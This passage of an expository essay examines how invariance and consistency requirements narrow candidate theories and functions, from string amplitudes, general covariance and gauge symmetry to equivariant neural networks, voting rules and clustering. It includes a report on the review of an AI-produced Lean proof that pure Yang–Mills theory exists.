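However, more computing power alone will not reduce the island to a point. Chang and colleagues explain that the bounds from a fixed set of correlations converge to a region slightly larger than the one the real theories fill. Shrinking it further takes new correlations, so they expect progress to depend on ever larger sets of equations.

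### Are string amplitudes the only consistent ones?

In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano wrote down an amplitude that physicists later recognised as the scattering of strings. The version for the massless spin-1 particles of the open superstring, without a standard factor that contains the polarisations, is

A(s, t) = −α′² Γ(−α′s) Γ(−α′t) / Γ(1 − α′s − α′t).

Here s and t are the squared energies in the two channels that the particles' fixed order allows, and α′ is a constant that sets the size of the strings. The function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers and becomes infinite at zero and the negative integers. The amplitude therefore has poles at s = 0, 1/α′, 2/α′ and so on, one for each squared mass a vibrating string can have. Exchanging s and t leaves the amplitude unchanged, so crossing holds.

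If consistency alone led to Veneziano's formula, physicists would have an argument for string theory that does not start from strings. Early evidence suggested that it does not. The Coon amplitude of 1969 has an extra parameter between 0 and 1 and becomes Veneziano's formula as that parameter approaches 1. In 2022 Clifford Cheung and Grant Remmen built a larger family of amplitudes with several adjustable parameters. These amplitudes behave well at high energy, and for some ranges of the parameters every exchanged particle contributes with the positive sign that unitarity requires. So the tests then in use allowed whole families of amplitudes.

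More recent work adds conditions. Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*, test whether the string amplitude is extreme in some respect among all the consistent ones. At low energy any candidate has the form

A = −1/(st) + A₀₀ + …

The term −1/(st) is the Yang–Mills amplitude. The constant A₀₀ measures the leading correction, from a term with four powers of the field strength. Veneziano's formula gives A₀₀ = α′²π²/6, or about 1.645α′². Wan and colleagues assume crossing, positive contributions from every exchanged particle, singularities only where particles can be exchanged, and a limit on how fast the amplitude grows with energy. They then look for the smallest A₀₀ these assumptions allow.

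Their constraints do not single out the string amplitude, although their numerical results suggested otherwise. In ten dimensions, with some of the next low-energy coefficients fixed at their string values, the smallest A₀₀ came within about one part in ten thousand of the string value, and the gap kept shrinking as they included more consequences of crossing. But the gap never closes completely. They constructed two explicit amplitudes with the string's mass spectrum and a smaller A₀₀, and proved that both satisfy the positivity condition at every mass and spin in four to ten dimensions.

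Wan and colleagues then added a condition they call forward ultrasoftness. When the particles barely change direction, the amplitude must fall exponentially as s becomes large in directions away from the real axis. Their two counterexamples fall only as a power of s, so the condition excludes them. Adding it also means that A₀₀ must be at least α′²π²/6. An amplitude at this minimum must have equally spaced squared masses, which fix a relation between the amplitudes for different particle orders. An earlier theorem shows that only Veneziano's formula satisfies that relation, again in four to ten dimensions.

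The table sets this result beside others that Wan and colleagues review. The added assumptions differ a good deal in strength.

| Added assumptions | What remains |
|---|---|
| Very soft behaviour at high energy, and residues with as few zeros as possible | Exactly Veneziano's amplitude |
| The string relation between amplitudes for different particle orders | Exactly Veneziano's amplitude |
| A spin-0 particle at the first massive level, with a string-like gap above it | A region with a sharp corner near Veneziano's amplitude |
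| The same, with that particle's coupling fixed relative to A₀₀ | A small island around Veneziano's amplitude |
| Equally spaced squared masses, two coefficients at their string values, and the smallest A₀₀ | Solutions close to Veneziano's amplitude |
| Forward ultrasoftness and the smallest A₀₀ | Exactly Veneziano's amplitude |

Probabilities have to add up to one in any theory, but no general principle requires forward ultrasoftness or the smallest possible A₀₀. Wan and colleagues took the softness condition from a known relation between open- and closed-string amplitudes. The condition also contains α′, so the string scale is an input. The exact result is therefore better evidence about what distinguishes string amplitudes than about whether they must describe nature. In comparable studies of closed strings, which include gravity, the Type II string amplitude lies well inside the allowed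 region, so not every string theory is extreme in this sense.

### Proving that Yang–Mills theory exists

These arguments rule out candidate theories without proving that a full theory remains. For example, the gluon amplitudes are unique in the leading approximation, but this does not guarantee that an exact quantum theory underlies them. Physicists had long used Yang–Mills theory with great success through approximations and simulations. But 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, explains that nobody had proved that the exact theory makes mathematical sense.

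Mathematicians consider a quantum field theory to exist if someone has constructed its correlations and shown that they satisfy a list of axioms, including versions of Lorentz invariance, locality and unitarity. They usually start with a grid of points, on which the theory is well defined, and let the spacing shrink to zero. The difficulty is showing that the results converge to finite limits. Tadeusz Balaban made much of the early progress in the 1980s. According to *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), he proved bounds that hold however fine the grid becomes, and later made progress towards such bounds in four dimensions.

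In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without quarks or other matter, exists in four dimensions. The proof builds in part on Balaban's work and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI took it to David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and he formed a committee of five physicists to review it. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory as part of a larger result that also concerns the theory of quarks and gluons and completions of the Standard Model.

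A computer can check that a proof is valid, but people have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-written code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. The committee focused on this problem from early on. In their 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported that they released the proof a week later with one part still missing.

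In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The check found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote its own stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

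A correct theorem of this kind would establish nothing about gluons if it stated only that some quantum field theory in four dimensions satisfies the axioms. A field whose particles never interact satisfies them, and physicists have known how to construct one for decades. If its particles have mass, it even has a mass gap, meaning that every particle has at least some minimum positive mass.

The official description of the prize problem, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, guards against this. It requires operators that correspond to the gauge-invariant combinations of the field strength. It also requires the correlations to agree at short distances with the standard calculations, in which the force weakens as particles get closer. A theory without interactions fails that second requirement. Douglas and colleagues do not list their tests in the November statement, so we cannot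 tell from it which of these properties, if any, the original theorem had left out.

The committee's work shows why checking a proof formally is separate from specifying the theorem well. Three papers in a large batch of mathematics that OpenAI released in October, none of them with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error, which a formal check by computer would typically catch. Such a check could not have caught the weak theorem, because every step of its proof was valid. Finding the weakness required people who already knew a lot about the properties Yang–Mills theory must have.

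The mass gap in Yang–Mills theory is still unproven. It would explain why nobody sees massless gluons travelling freely, even though the Lagrangian contains no mass. Konrad Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler proved in 1978 that the theory on a grid has a gap when the force at the grid scale is strong. That force becomes weak as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, so their proof does not cover the continuum theory that now exists.

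## Invariance requirements that are empty or false

The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its Yang–Mills proof was true but too weak. Invariance requirements can also be too weak, and some that look strict exclude no theory. Others exclude the correct theory because nature lacks the required symmetry.

### Kretschmann's objection

Einstein presented general relativity in 1915 as the result of a search for generally covariant equations, which keep their form under any change of spacetime coordinates. In 1917 Erich Kretschmann objected that requiring general covariance had not limited the theory's physical content. He argued that anyone could, with enough mathematical effort, write any theory of space and time in generally covariant form.

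Norton's *General covariance, gauge theories, and the Kretschmann objection* shows how to do this for special relativity. In the usual coordinates, the squared interval between neighbouring events is c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz², and a free body has zero acceleration. Both formulas fail in rotating coordinates. To repair them, we replace the fixed coefficients with a metric g_ik that can vary from point to point, and add the equation R_iklm = 0, which sets the curvature of spacetime to zero everywhere. Free bodies then follow the straightest paths the metric allows. These equations hold in all coordinates, but they describe the same flat spacetime as before.

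Norton compares this to putting the formula E = mc² into Newtonian mechanics. The kinetic energy of a body is K = ½mv². If we define E as 2K and rename the speed v as c, Newton's theory contains E = mc², but its content has not changed.

The objection works only if we are free to introduce new variables. Norton points out that restricting the reformulation, for example by limiting extra variables, can give the requirement content again. In Lovelock's theorem, for example, requiring the same form in all coordinates leads to Einstein's equation only because the theorem also excludes any gravitational field besides the metric and any derivative beyond the second.

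This reply is hard to turn into a general definition of "real" covariance. *Empirical Equivalence, Artificial Gauge Freedom and a Generalized Kretschmann Objection* (Pitts, 2009) reports that Einstein conceded Kretschmann's point and answered that general relativity is simplest in generally covariant form, while other theories become more complicated. Pitts prefers to look for "clock fields", preferred coordinates disguised as extra fields. Special relativity needs them to become generally covariant, but general relativity does not.

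Another proposal is to require that the equations follow from a generally covariant action. Struyve (2025), in *On the action principle as a guide to substantive general covariance*, shows that this is not enough. To get any equation f = 0 from an action, we can multiply f² by a new variable λ and integrate over time. Varying λ gives f² = 0, and varying anything else gives terms that contain f, so they vanish too. λ can take any value, so it adds no physics. The same construction, with the curvature in place of f, produces flat spacetime from a generally covariant action. We could forbid redundant variables like λ, but Struyve notes that this would also rule out general relativity, which has redundant variables of its own.

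### The Stueckelberg trick

Gauge symmetry faces a similar objection. The textbook gauge argument rules out the photon mass term ½μ²A_a A^a. *Theoretical Aspects of Massive Gravity* (2011) explains how to keep both the mass and the symmetry by replacing A with A + ∂χ, where χ is a new field. F_ab does not change under this replacement, and the Lagrangian becomes

L = −¼F_ab F^ab + ½μ²(A_a + ∂_aχ)(A^a + ∂^aχ).

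We stipulate that χ becomes χ + Λ whenever A becomes A − ∂Λ. This leaves A + ∂χ unchanged, so the Lagrangian is gauge invariant. Choosing Λ = −χ removes the new field and recovers the original Lagrangian. Both versions describe the same massive photon, which has three polarisations.

*The Stueckelberg Field*, by Ruegg and Ruiz-Altaba, traces the extra field to Ernst Stueckelberg's 1938 work on nuclear forces. Physicists have since extended the trick widely. *Theoretical Aspects of Massive Gravity* concludes that any theory can be made a gauge theory by adding redundant variables, and calls gauge symmetry "a complete sham". Arkani-Hamed and colleagues say the special gauge theories are those that achieve the symmetry with the fewest degrees of freedom. Maxwell's photon, for instance, has only two polarisations.

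We can also remove χ by solving its equation of motion and substituting the solution into the Lagrangian. The resulting Lagrangian is gauge invariant, but it divides by the wave operator, so it is no longer local. The photon's masslessness therefore follows from gauge symmetry only if we also require locality and exclude extra fields. Whether nature meets these conditions is an empirical question. Ruegg and Ruiz-Altaba cite measurements that put any photon mass below 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolts.

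François (2018), in *Artificial vs Substantial Gauge Symmetries*, uses locality to separate the two kinds of symmetry in his title. A gauge symmetry is artificial if we can rewrite the theory in terms of local quantities that the gauge transformations leave unchanged. A + ∂χ is such a quantity, so the symmetry of the massive theory is artificial. The gauge-invariant electron field that Paul Dirac constructed in 1955 depends on the electromagnetic field throughout space, so it is nonlocal. François acknowledges that a successful rewriting proves a symmetry is artificial, but repeated failure is only provisional evidence that it is substantial. *Geometric relational framework for general-relativistic gauge field theories* (2024) reports a consensus that this trade-off between gauge invariance and locality is what makes a gauge symmetry substantive.

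Quantum consistency also limits the trick. According to Ruegg and Ruiz-Altaba, nobody has found a Stueckelberg version of Yang–Mills forces that is both renormalizable and unitary, and the Higgs mechanism remains the only known way to give the force carriers mass while keeping both properties. So anyone can write down a gauge-invariant Lagrangian, but other requirements may still exclude it.

### Making any function invariant

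For learned functions, adding a symmetry is even easier. Let f be any function of an input x, and take a finite group of N transformations g. The average

f̄(x) = (1/N) Σ f(gx)

is exactly invariant, however badly f behaved. If we first transform x by some member h of the group, the sum contains the same N terms in a different order. If the output should turn with the input, we undo each transformation on the output before averaging, using g⁻¹f(gx). For all rotations, an average over every angle replaces the sum. Boosts have no such average, because there is no way to spread equal weight over an unlimited range of them.

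Suppose a program should output 1 for a slide that shows cancer, but it outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 for one such slide in four orientations. If we average the four outputs, the program gives 0.25 for every orientation, so it passes a test of invariance under quarter turns perfectly. But it is still badly wrong, and averaging has only reduced its mean squared error from 0.575 to 0.5625.

The small improvement is an instance of a general formula. For a target that is constant on an orbit (all the inputs that the group turns into one another),

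mean squared error = (average output − target)² + variance of the outputs.

Averaging removes the variance, here 0.0125, and leaves the first term unchanged. It also gives no information about other slides, because rotation relates a slide only to rotated copies of itself.

Most functions are not invariant, so requiring invariance excludes them. But every excluded function has an invariant counterpart, which may be almost as wrong. As with general covariance, the requirement can be more restrictive when the candidates are limited. For example, a linear function that must stay the same when one of its inputs changes sign cannot depend on that input.

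A constant function satisfies every invariance requirement, so adding more of them to the partial specification will never exclude it. For example, a program that reports "no cancer" for every slide is invariant under rotation, reflection, changes of stain and any other transformation. If 2 per cent of slides show cancer, the program is right 98 per cent of the time. Excluding it takes a different sort of requirement, such as a labeled slide that shows cancer, or a rule that the output must change when a tumour is added to the image.

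The counterpart in physics is the theory whose particles never interact. It satisfies the axioms for a quantum field theory, and even the uniqueness theorem for gluons allows it, because that theorem fixes the amplitude only up to an overall constant, which can be zero. Physicists rule this solution out because they observe particles scattering.

### Units and the pendulum

*Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive symmetries from active ones. A passive symmetry comes from a free choice of description, such as the units, the direction of the coordinate axes or the order in which we list a molecule's atoms. It holds exactly and needs no experiment to establish it. An active symmetry is an observed regularity, which an experiment could refute. The way a protein folds cannot depend on the axes we use to describe it, which is a passive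 symmetry. It probably does not depend on the protein's orientation relative to the earth's gravity either, but this is an active symmetry and needs evidence.

General covariance is passive, so Kretschmann's objection might suggest that passive symmetries never restrict anything. A pendulum shows that they can once we have fixed the list of variables. Suppose that the period T depends only on the mass m of the bob, the length ℓ of the string, the strength of gravity g and the angle θ of release. The units of these quantities are kilograms, metres, metres per second squared and none. To get seconds from the product mᵃℓᵇgᶜ, we need

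a = 0, b + c = 0, −2c = 1,

so b = ½ and c = −½. The period must therefore be

T = √(ℓ/g) F(θ).

Requiring consistent units has reduced an unknown function of four variables to an unknown function of one, without any measurement of a pendulum. The period doesn't depend on the mass, and it doubles when the string is four times as long. But units don't determine F. The equation of motion gives 2π for small swings and about 7.42 for a release from 90 degrees. Villar and colleagues give similar results for the time to fall from a height h, which is a constant times √(h/g), and for the distance a projectile travels, which is v²/g times an unknown function of the launch angle.

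The argument depends on the list being complete. If we leave out g, no combination of the remaining variables has units of time, so the omission is obvious. Other omissions are harder to notice. In air, the period also depends on the air's density ρ and the bob's diameter d. F can then depend on d/ℓ and on ρd³/m as well as on the angle, so the mass matters again. A formula that leaves out the air still has correct units, but it is wrong for a light bob.

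Villar and colleagues' main example is the light from a hot object. If the light's intensity depends only on its wavelength λ, the object's temperature, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k (which relates temperature to energy), then only one formula for the intensity has the right units, apart from a numerical factor. That formula is proportional to 1/λ⁴, so it gives an infinite total energy at short wavelengths. Max Planck avoided this in 1900 by introducing a new constant, h.

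To test whether a network could discover the omission, Villar and colleagues generated noisy data from Planck's formula and trained three models. The first, restricted to the four original quantities and to correct units, could not fit the data. The second could also use one unknown constant, whose size and units the researchers chose by checking the model's predictions on held-out data. It fitted well and outperformed the third, an ordinary network without the units requirement. The chosen constant had the units of ck/h² and was less than twice the true value of ck/h².

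An omitted variable can also turn a true symmetry into a false one. Villar and colleagues trained models to predict the motion of two masses joined by springs and swinging under gravity. If we rotate everything, including the direction of gravity, the motion rotates too. Rotating the masses alone has this effect only when the rotation is about the vertical. A model that is equivariant under all rotations but isn't given the direction of gravity therefore has a symmetry that the real system lacks. When the researchers added an unknown vector for the model to learn, the learned vector came within about a hundredth of a degree of the true direction of gravity. In both experiments they already knew what kind of quantity was missing, and they warn that several missing quantities may be impossible to tell apart.

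Most invariances that people want from an image classifier, which Villar and colleagues call observer symmetries, are less exact than these. For example, moving a camera slightly keeps the subject of an image the same but reveals some details and hides others, so no exact group of transformations connects the two images.

### Parity

Until 1957 most physicists assumed that the laws of nature are the same for a process and its mirror image, a symmetry called parity. They had good evidence for it in electromagnetism and the strong force. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang looked for evidence that it also holds for the weak force, which causes the radioactive decay of many nuclei, and found none. Experimenters had studied such decays for decades but had not measured any quantity that could reveal a violation.

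Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then measured one. They cooled cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei, each of which emits an electron when it decays. Reversing all positions and velocities reverses the electron's momentum p but not the nuclear spin J, because a wheel reflected in this way still turns in the same direction. J·p therefore changes sign. If the law had mirror symmetry, J·p would average to zero, with as many electrons leaving along the spin as against it. Wu's group found that more electrons left against the spin.

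Requiring mirror symmetry of all candidate laws would have excluded the Standard Model, in which the carriers of SU(2) act only on left-handed particles. The error was to assume that a symmetry well tested for some forces also held for one where nobody had tested it. Physicists then proposed a weaker requirement, that the laws stay the same if a reflection also exchanges matter and antimatter. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found decays of particles called kaons that violate this symmetry too.

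### SU(5) and proton decay

Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the SU(5) theory in 1974. Each of its fermion fields contains both quarks and leptons, so some of its force carriers turn one into the other, and protons must decay. The proton's lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of these carriers' mass. In the simplest version, we can find that mass from the energy at which the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces would become equally strong. Calculations around 1980 gave a lifetime of about 10³⁰ years, uncertain by a factor of ten or more either way.

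The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan can detect flashes of light from such decays in a tank of 50,000 tons of water. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) reports a lower limit of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years on the proton's lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion, using data equivalent to observing 450,000 tons of water for one year. That much water contains about 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons. If protons lived for 10³⁰ years on average, about 150,000 of them would decay in that year.

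This rules out the simplest SU(5) theory, but not every theory with that symmetry. Additional particles can change the energy at which the forces become equally strong, and a tenfold increase in the carriers' mass makes the proton's lifetime 10,000 times longer. The prediction depended on both the symmetry and a choice of particles, so either could be wrong.

The limit also applies to one particular decay. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* that physicists assume the decay into a positron and one pion is the most common in many unified theories. Calculations that do not start from a particular unified theory suggest that decays into two pions could be about as frequent. The group searched for two such decays and found one candidate event for each, consistent with the background from atmospheric neutrinos. The resulting limits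 are 7.2 × 10³³ years for the decay with a positron and 4.5 × 10³³ years for the decay with an antimuon, the positron's heavier relative.

### Tests of Lorentz invariance

Lorentz invariance has survived much stricter tests than parity had in 1956. A modern version of the Michelson–Morley experiment, published in 2015, compared the frequencies of microwaves in two very cold sapphire crystals on a turntable. The speed of light was the same in all directions to about one part in 10¹⁸. In 2017 detectors recorded gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars, and gamma rays arrived 1.7 seconds later, after both had travelled for about 130 million years. The speeds of gravity and light therefore agree to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

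Some speculative theories of quantum gravity make the speed of light depend slightly on its energy. In 2022 the LHAASO observatory in China recorded gamma rays of very different energies from an explosion about two billion light-years away. These observations imply that if the speed changes in proportion to energy, the effect would become large only at or above ten times the Planck energy, the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects in gravity to become strong.

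These results make Lorentz invariance one of the safest requirements to impose, but they do not cover every boost. Experimenters can test the whole range of rotations by turning an apparatus through every angle, whereas boost speeds can be arbitrarily close to the speed of light, so any experiment reaches only some of them.

### Imposing a false symmetry on a network

We can calculate the harm that a false requirement does to a network. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) introduced three terms for the relation between a network's symmetry and its task. Suppose a network that reads digits gives the same answer when an image is turned upside down. For a 0 this is correct equivariance, since the digit is still a 0. For a 6 it is incorrect, since the digit becomes a 9. For a 4 it is extrinsic, since an upside-down 4 does not occur in the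 data.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves lower bounds on the resulting error. An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label. Even if it chooses the most common correct label in the orbit, it misclassifies every input whose correct label is different. Adding up these unavoidable errors over all orbits gives the bound, which holds for any size of network and any amount of training data.

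A network invariant under rotation must confuse 6 with 9, so if all ten digits are equally common, it misclassifies at least 10 per cent of images. Wang and colleagues tested this with a network invariant under quarter turns and reflections. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Ordinary network | Invariant network | Predicted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed digits, all | 96.6 | 92.5 | 90 |
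| Printed 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 50 |
| Printed 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 | 50 |
| Handwritten digits, all | 98.2 | 96.2 | |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.6 | 91.8 | |

The invariant network did slightly better than the predicted maximum for printed digits. Wang and colleagues suggest that in some fonts an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6, so the two are not always in the same orbit. Accuracy on handwritten 2s is reduced because a reflected 2 can look like a 5.

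The prediction was closer in a simulated robot task. The robot either stacked two objects, where swapping left and right makes no difference, or sorted them by pushing a red one left and a yellow one right. A network that treats mirror images alike can do no better than chance at sorting. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, its success rate can be at most 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to this limit.

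For numerical outputs, the invariant function with the lowest mean squared error outputs the mean of the correct values in each orbit. Its error is the variance of the correct values within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. When the inputs in an orbit are equally common, averaging a perfect network over the group produces this function. Averaging under a true symmetry then never increases the mean squared error, but averaging a perfect network under a false one raises its error from zero to this within-orbit variance. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends these bounds to calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

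Extrinsic equivariance is harder to judge, because the transformed inputs have no correct answers for the constraint to contradict. The 2022 paper suggested that it might help a network learn, but Wang and colleagues found cases where it does harm. In one, the robot again sorted objects, but the left and right sides of its workspace were now different shades of grey. Mirror images of the scenes no longer occurred in the data, so in principle the symmetric network could learn to tell left from right by the shades. It succeeded in 71.5 per cent of trials, compared with 99.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

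To calculate any of these bounds, we need the correct outputs and the frequency of each input, and Wang and colleagues describe this requirement as the main limitation of their theory. To refute a proposed symmetry, we need only two inputs that the group maps to each other and to which experts give different answers. Testing the network will not reveal such a pair, because a network with the symmetry built in gives both inputs the same answer.

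## How far invariances narrow a set of functions

If we assume an invariance that the correct function lacks, we exclude that function. To see how many functions a true invariance excludes, we can start with a set of candidates small enough to count.

### Functions of five bits

A function that turns five bits into a single bit has 2⁵ = 32 possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 such functions.

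Suppose first that reordering the inputs must not change the output. The output can then depend only on how many of the bits are 1, a number from 0 to 5. Choosing an output for each of these six counts gives 2⁶ = 64 possible functions.

Next, suppose that flipping every input must flip the output. The output for five 1s is then the opposite of the output for none, and likewise for four and one, and for three and two. Three free choices remain, so there are 8 functions.

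The last requirement is monotonicity, which means that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. If two 1s gave the output 1, three would have to give 0 by the flipping rule, which would break monotonicity. So two or fewer 1s must give 0 and three or more must give 1, which leaves only majority rule.

The result is the same whatever order we apply the requirements in, but they differ greatly in how much they exclude.

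| Requirements | Functions left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,294,967,296 |
| Flipping | 65,536 |
| Monotonicity | 7,581 |
| Reordering | 64 |
| Flipping and monotonicity | 81 |
| Reordering and flipping | 8 |
| Reordering and monotonicity | 7 |
| All three | 1 |

Invariance to reordering excludes the most functions because there are 120 ways to reorder five bits and only 32 inputs to connect. Without it, 81 functions remain, including five that copy one bit and ignore the rest.

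### Voting rules and clustering

If the bits are votes between two options, this is a special case of a theorem in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952), which holds for any number of voters and allows abstentions and ties. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) lists the theorem's four conditions. The rule must give one result for every set of votes, ignore who cast which vote, and reverse the result when everyone reverses their vote. It must also be positively responsive, which means that if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, it wins. Only majority rule meets all four conditions. If we drop one, other rules become possible, such as counting one person's vote twice or requiring two-thirds for one of the options.

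The exact wording of the last condition matters. Suppose five people all vote and the result can be a tie. If we require only that extra support never hurts an option, four rules remain: majority rule, a rule that requires four votes to win, a rule that requires all five, and a rule that always declares a tie. The fourth rule is a constant function, which no invariance can exclude. Manning (2025), in *A tour of social choice theory*, uses this weaker condition and so must also require that ties be as rare as possible.

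If the number of bits is even and the function cannot output a tie, no function satisfies the first two requirements. For example, flipping every bit of a four-bit input with two 1s gives another input with two 1s. The output must stay the same because the new input is a reordering of the original, but it must also change because every bit was flipped.

The uniqueness of majority rule also depends on which group of reorderings must leave the result unchanged. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) don't demand invariance under every reordering. They require only that, for any two voters, some reordering puts one in the other's place and never changes a result. With five voters, majority rule is still the only rule left. With nine it is not, because we can divide the voters into three counties of three, let each county choose a representative by majority,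 and let the representatives vote. Four voters can then outvote five if they hold two of the three votes in each of two counties.

For larger electorates, Bartholdi and colleagues find rules of this kind in which a group of about 2√n of the n voters can decide the result, and prove that no group smaller than √n can. For 140 million voters, √n is nearly 12,000. They also show that requiring every pair of voters to have the same role as every other pair makes majority rule unique again for most large n.

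A short list of requirements can leave only unacceptable functions. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He required that the group adopt any ranking on which everyone agrees, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that satisfy both requirements are dictatorships, in which the group ranking copies one person's.

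Clustering, which divides points into groups using only the distances between them, gives another empty result. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering function has all three of these properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the groups.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the output for some set of distances.
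- Consistency: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between them does not change the groups.

Two points are enough to show the conflict. There is only one distance between them, and under scale invariance its size cannot affect the result. The function must therefore always join the points or always separate them, but richness requires both outcomes to be possible.

*A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Zadeh and Ben-David, 2012) avoids the conflict by changing the candidate set. It includes the number of groups, k, in the input and requires richness only among groupings into k groups. Several common methods then have all three properties, including single linkage, which starts with every point in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until k remain.

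Two further properties make single linkage the only possibility. The output must depend only on the order of the distances, not their sizes, and it must be the same for any two data sets with the same minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. Zadeh and Ben-David don't expect every clustering function to have the spanning-tree property, so their theorem identifies the tasks that suit single linkage without showing that it is the right method in general. *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) reviews other lists of axioms that lead to single linkage.

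### Linear maps

Networks work with numbers more often than bits, and most of their adjustable numbers, or weights, belong to linear maps. A linear map from a signal of 100 numbers, such as a short sound recording, to another of the same length has a weight W_mn for the effect of each input n on each output m, or 10,000 weights in total.

The next requirement is that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, with numbers that leave one end re-entering at the other. For a shift of s places, this gives W_(m+s)(n+s) = W_mn, so each weight depends only on the difference m − n. There are 100 such differences, so 100 weights are free. A map of this form is a convolution. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) calls the sharing of weights "the unique answer to a symmetry demand", and *Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier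 Multiplexers* (2026) gives the general reduction from N² weights to N.

Image networks usually also impose a form of locality, in which each output depends only on a small window of inputs. Combining shift equivariance with a window of three inputs leaves 3 weights. The window alone would leave 300, so in this example locality narrows the set of functions less than shift equivariance does.

If the map must be equivariant under every reordering of the 100 positions, 2 weights remain. Some reordering takes any position to any other, so the 100 weights that connect a position to itself must be equal. Some reordering also takes any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so the remaining 9,900 weights must be equal too. As Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved, every such map has the form

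T(x) = ax + b(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀)**1**,

where **1** is a signal of 100 ones. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) obtains the same two constants by splitting the signal into its average and the deviations from it, which the map can only multiply by one number each.

| Requirement on the linear map | Free weights |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Window of three | 300 |
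| Equivariance under cyclic shifts | 100 |
| Shifts and window of three | 3 |
| Equivariance under all reorderings | 2 |

The 2 does not depend on the signal's length, but *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the number of shift-equivariant maps grows with that length.

*Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks* (Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues, 2018) extends the count to graphs, which are sets of points with a number attached to each pair. A graph of 100 points has 10,000 such numbers, so a general linear map from one graph to another has 100 million weights. Equivariance under renumbering the points leaves 15 free weights. Each weight has four indices, two for the input pair and two for the output pair, and renumbering preserves only which of the four are equal. Weights with the same pattern of equal indices must therefore have the same value, and there are 15 patterns. For data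 on triples of points, there are six indices and 203 patterns. The number of free weights thus grows with the complexity of the data, much as the list of allowed terms in the Standard Model grows with dimension.

An earlier design allowed separate renumberings of the rows and columns of the 100-by-100 table. This larger group leaves only 4 weights, but it excludes useful functions. For example, the sum of the table's diagonal stays the same when we renumber the points but changes when we shuffle the rows alone. Maron and colleagues found that the earlier networks could not learn this sum, while networks with all 15 weights could.

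### Why stacking layers restores an infinite family

The counts of 100 and 2 weights are each for a single linear map. Composing two equivariant linear maps gives another equivariant linear map, so stacking them produces no new kind of function. Networks therefore apply a nonlinear function σ to each number between the linear maps, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. They also run many linear maps side by side.

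A short argument shows how much this adds. Consider a general network with one intermediate layer and no symmetry,

F(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where each wᵢ is a list of 100 weights, and aᵢ and bᵢ are numbers. With enough terms, such a network can approximate any continuous function f on a bounded region as closely as we like. If we average F over the 100 cyclic shifts g, we get

F̄(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ × (1/100) Σ_g σ(wᵢ·gx + bᵢ).

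For a fixed i, the 100 numbers wᵢ·gx are the output of a convolution. F̄ is therefore an ordinary convolutional network, which applies convolutions, then σ, then a sum over positions. If f is invariant and F is within ε of it everywhere, F̄ is also within ε of f, because averaging leaves f unchanged and cannot increase the largest error. So convolutional networks of this kind can approximate every continuous shift-invariant function, including all those that give wrong answers.

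*Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons* (2020) proves this for any finite group that permutes the inputs, and for equivariant functions as well. The intermediate layer needs one unit per member of the group for each i, which is impractical when the group is all reorderings of 100 numbers.

Zaheer and colleagues found a more economical form for functions that do not depend on the order of their inputs:

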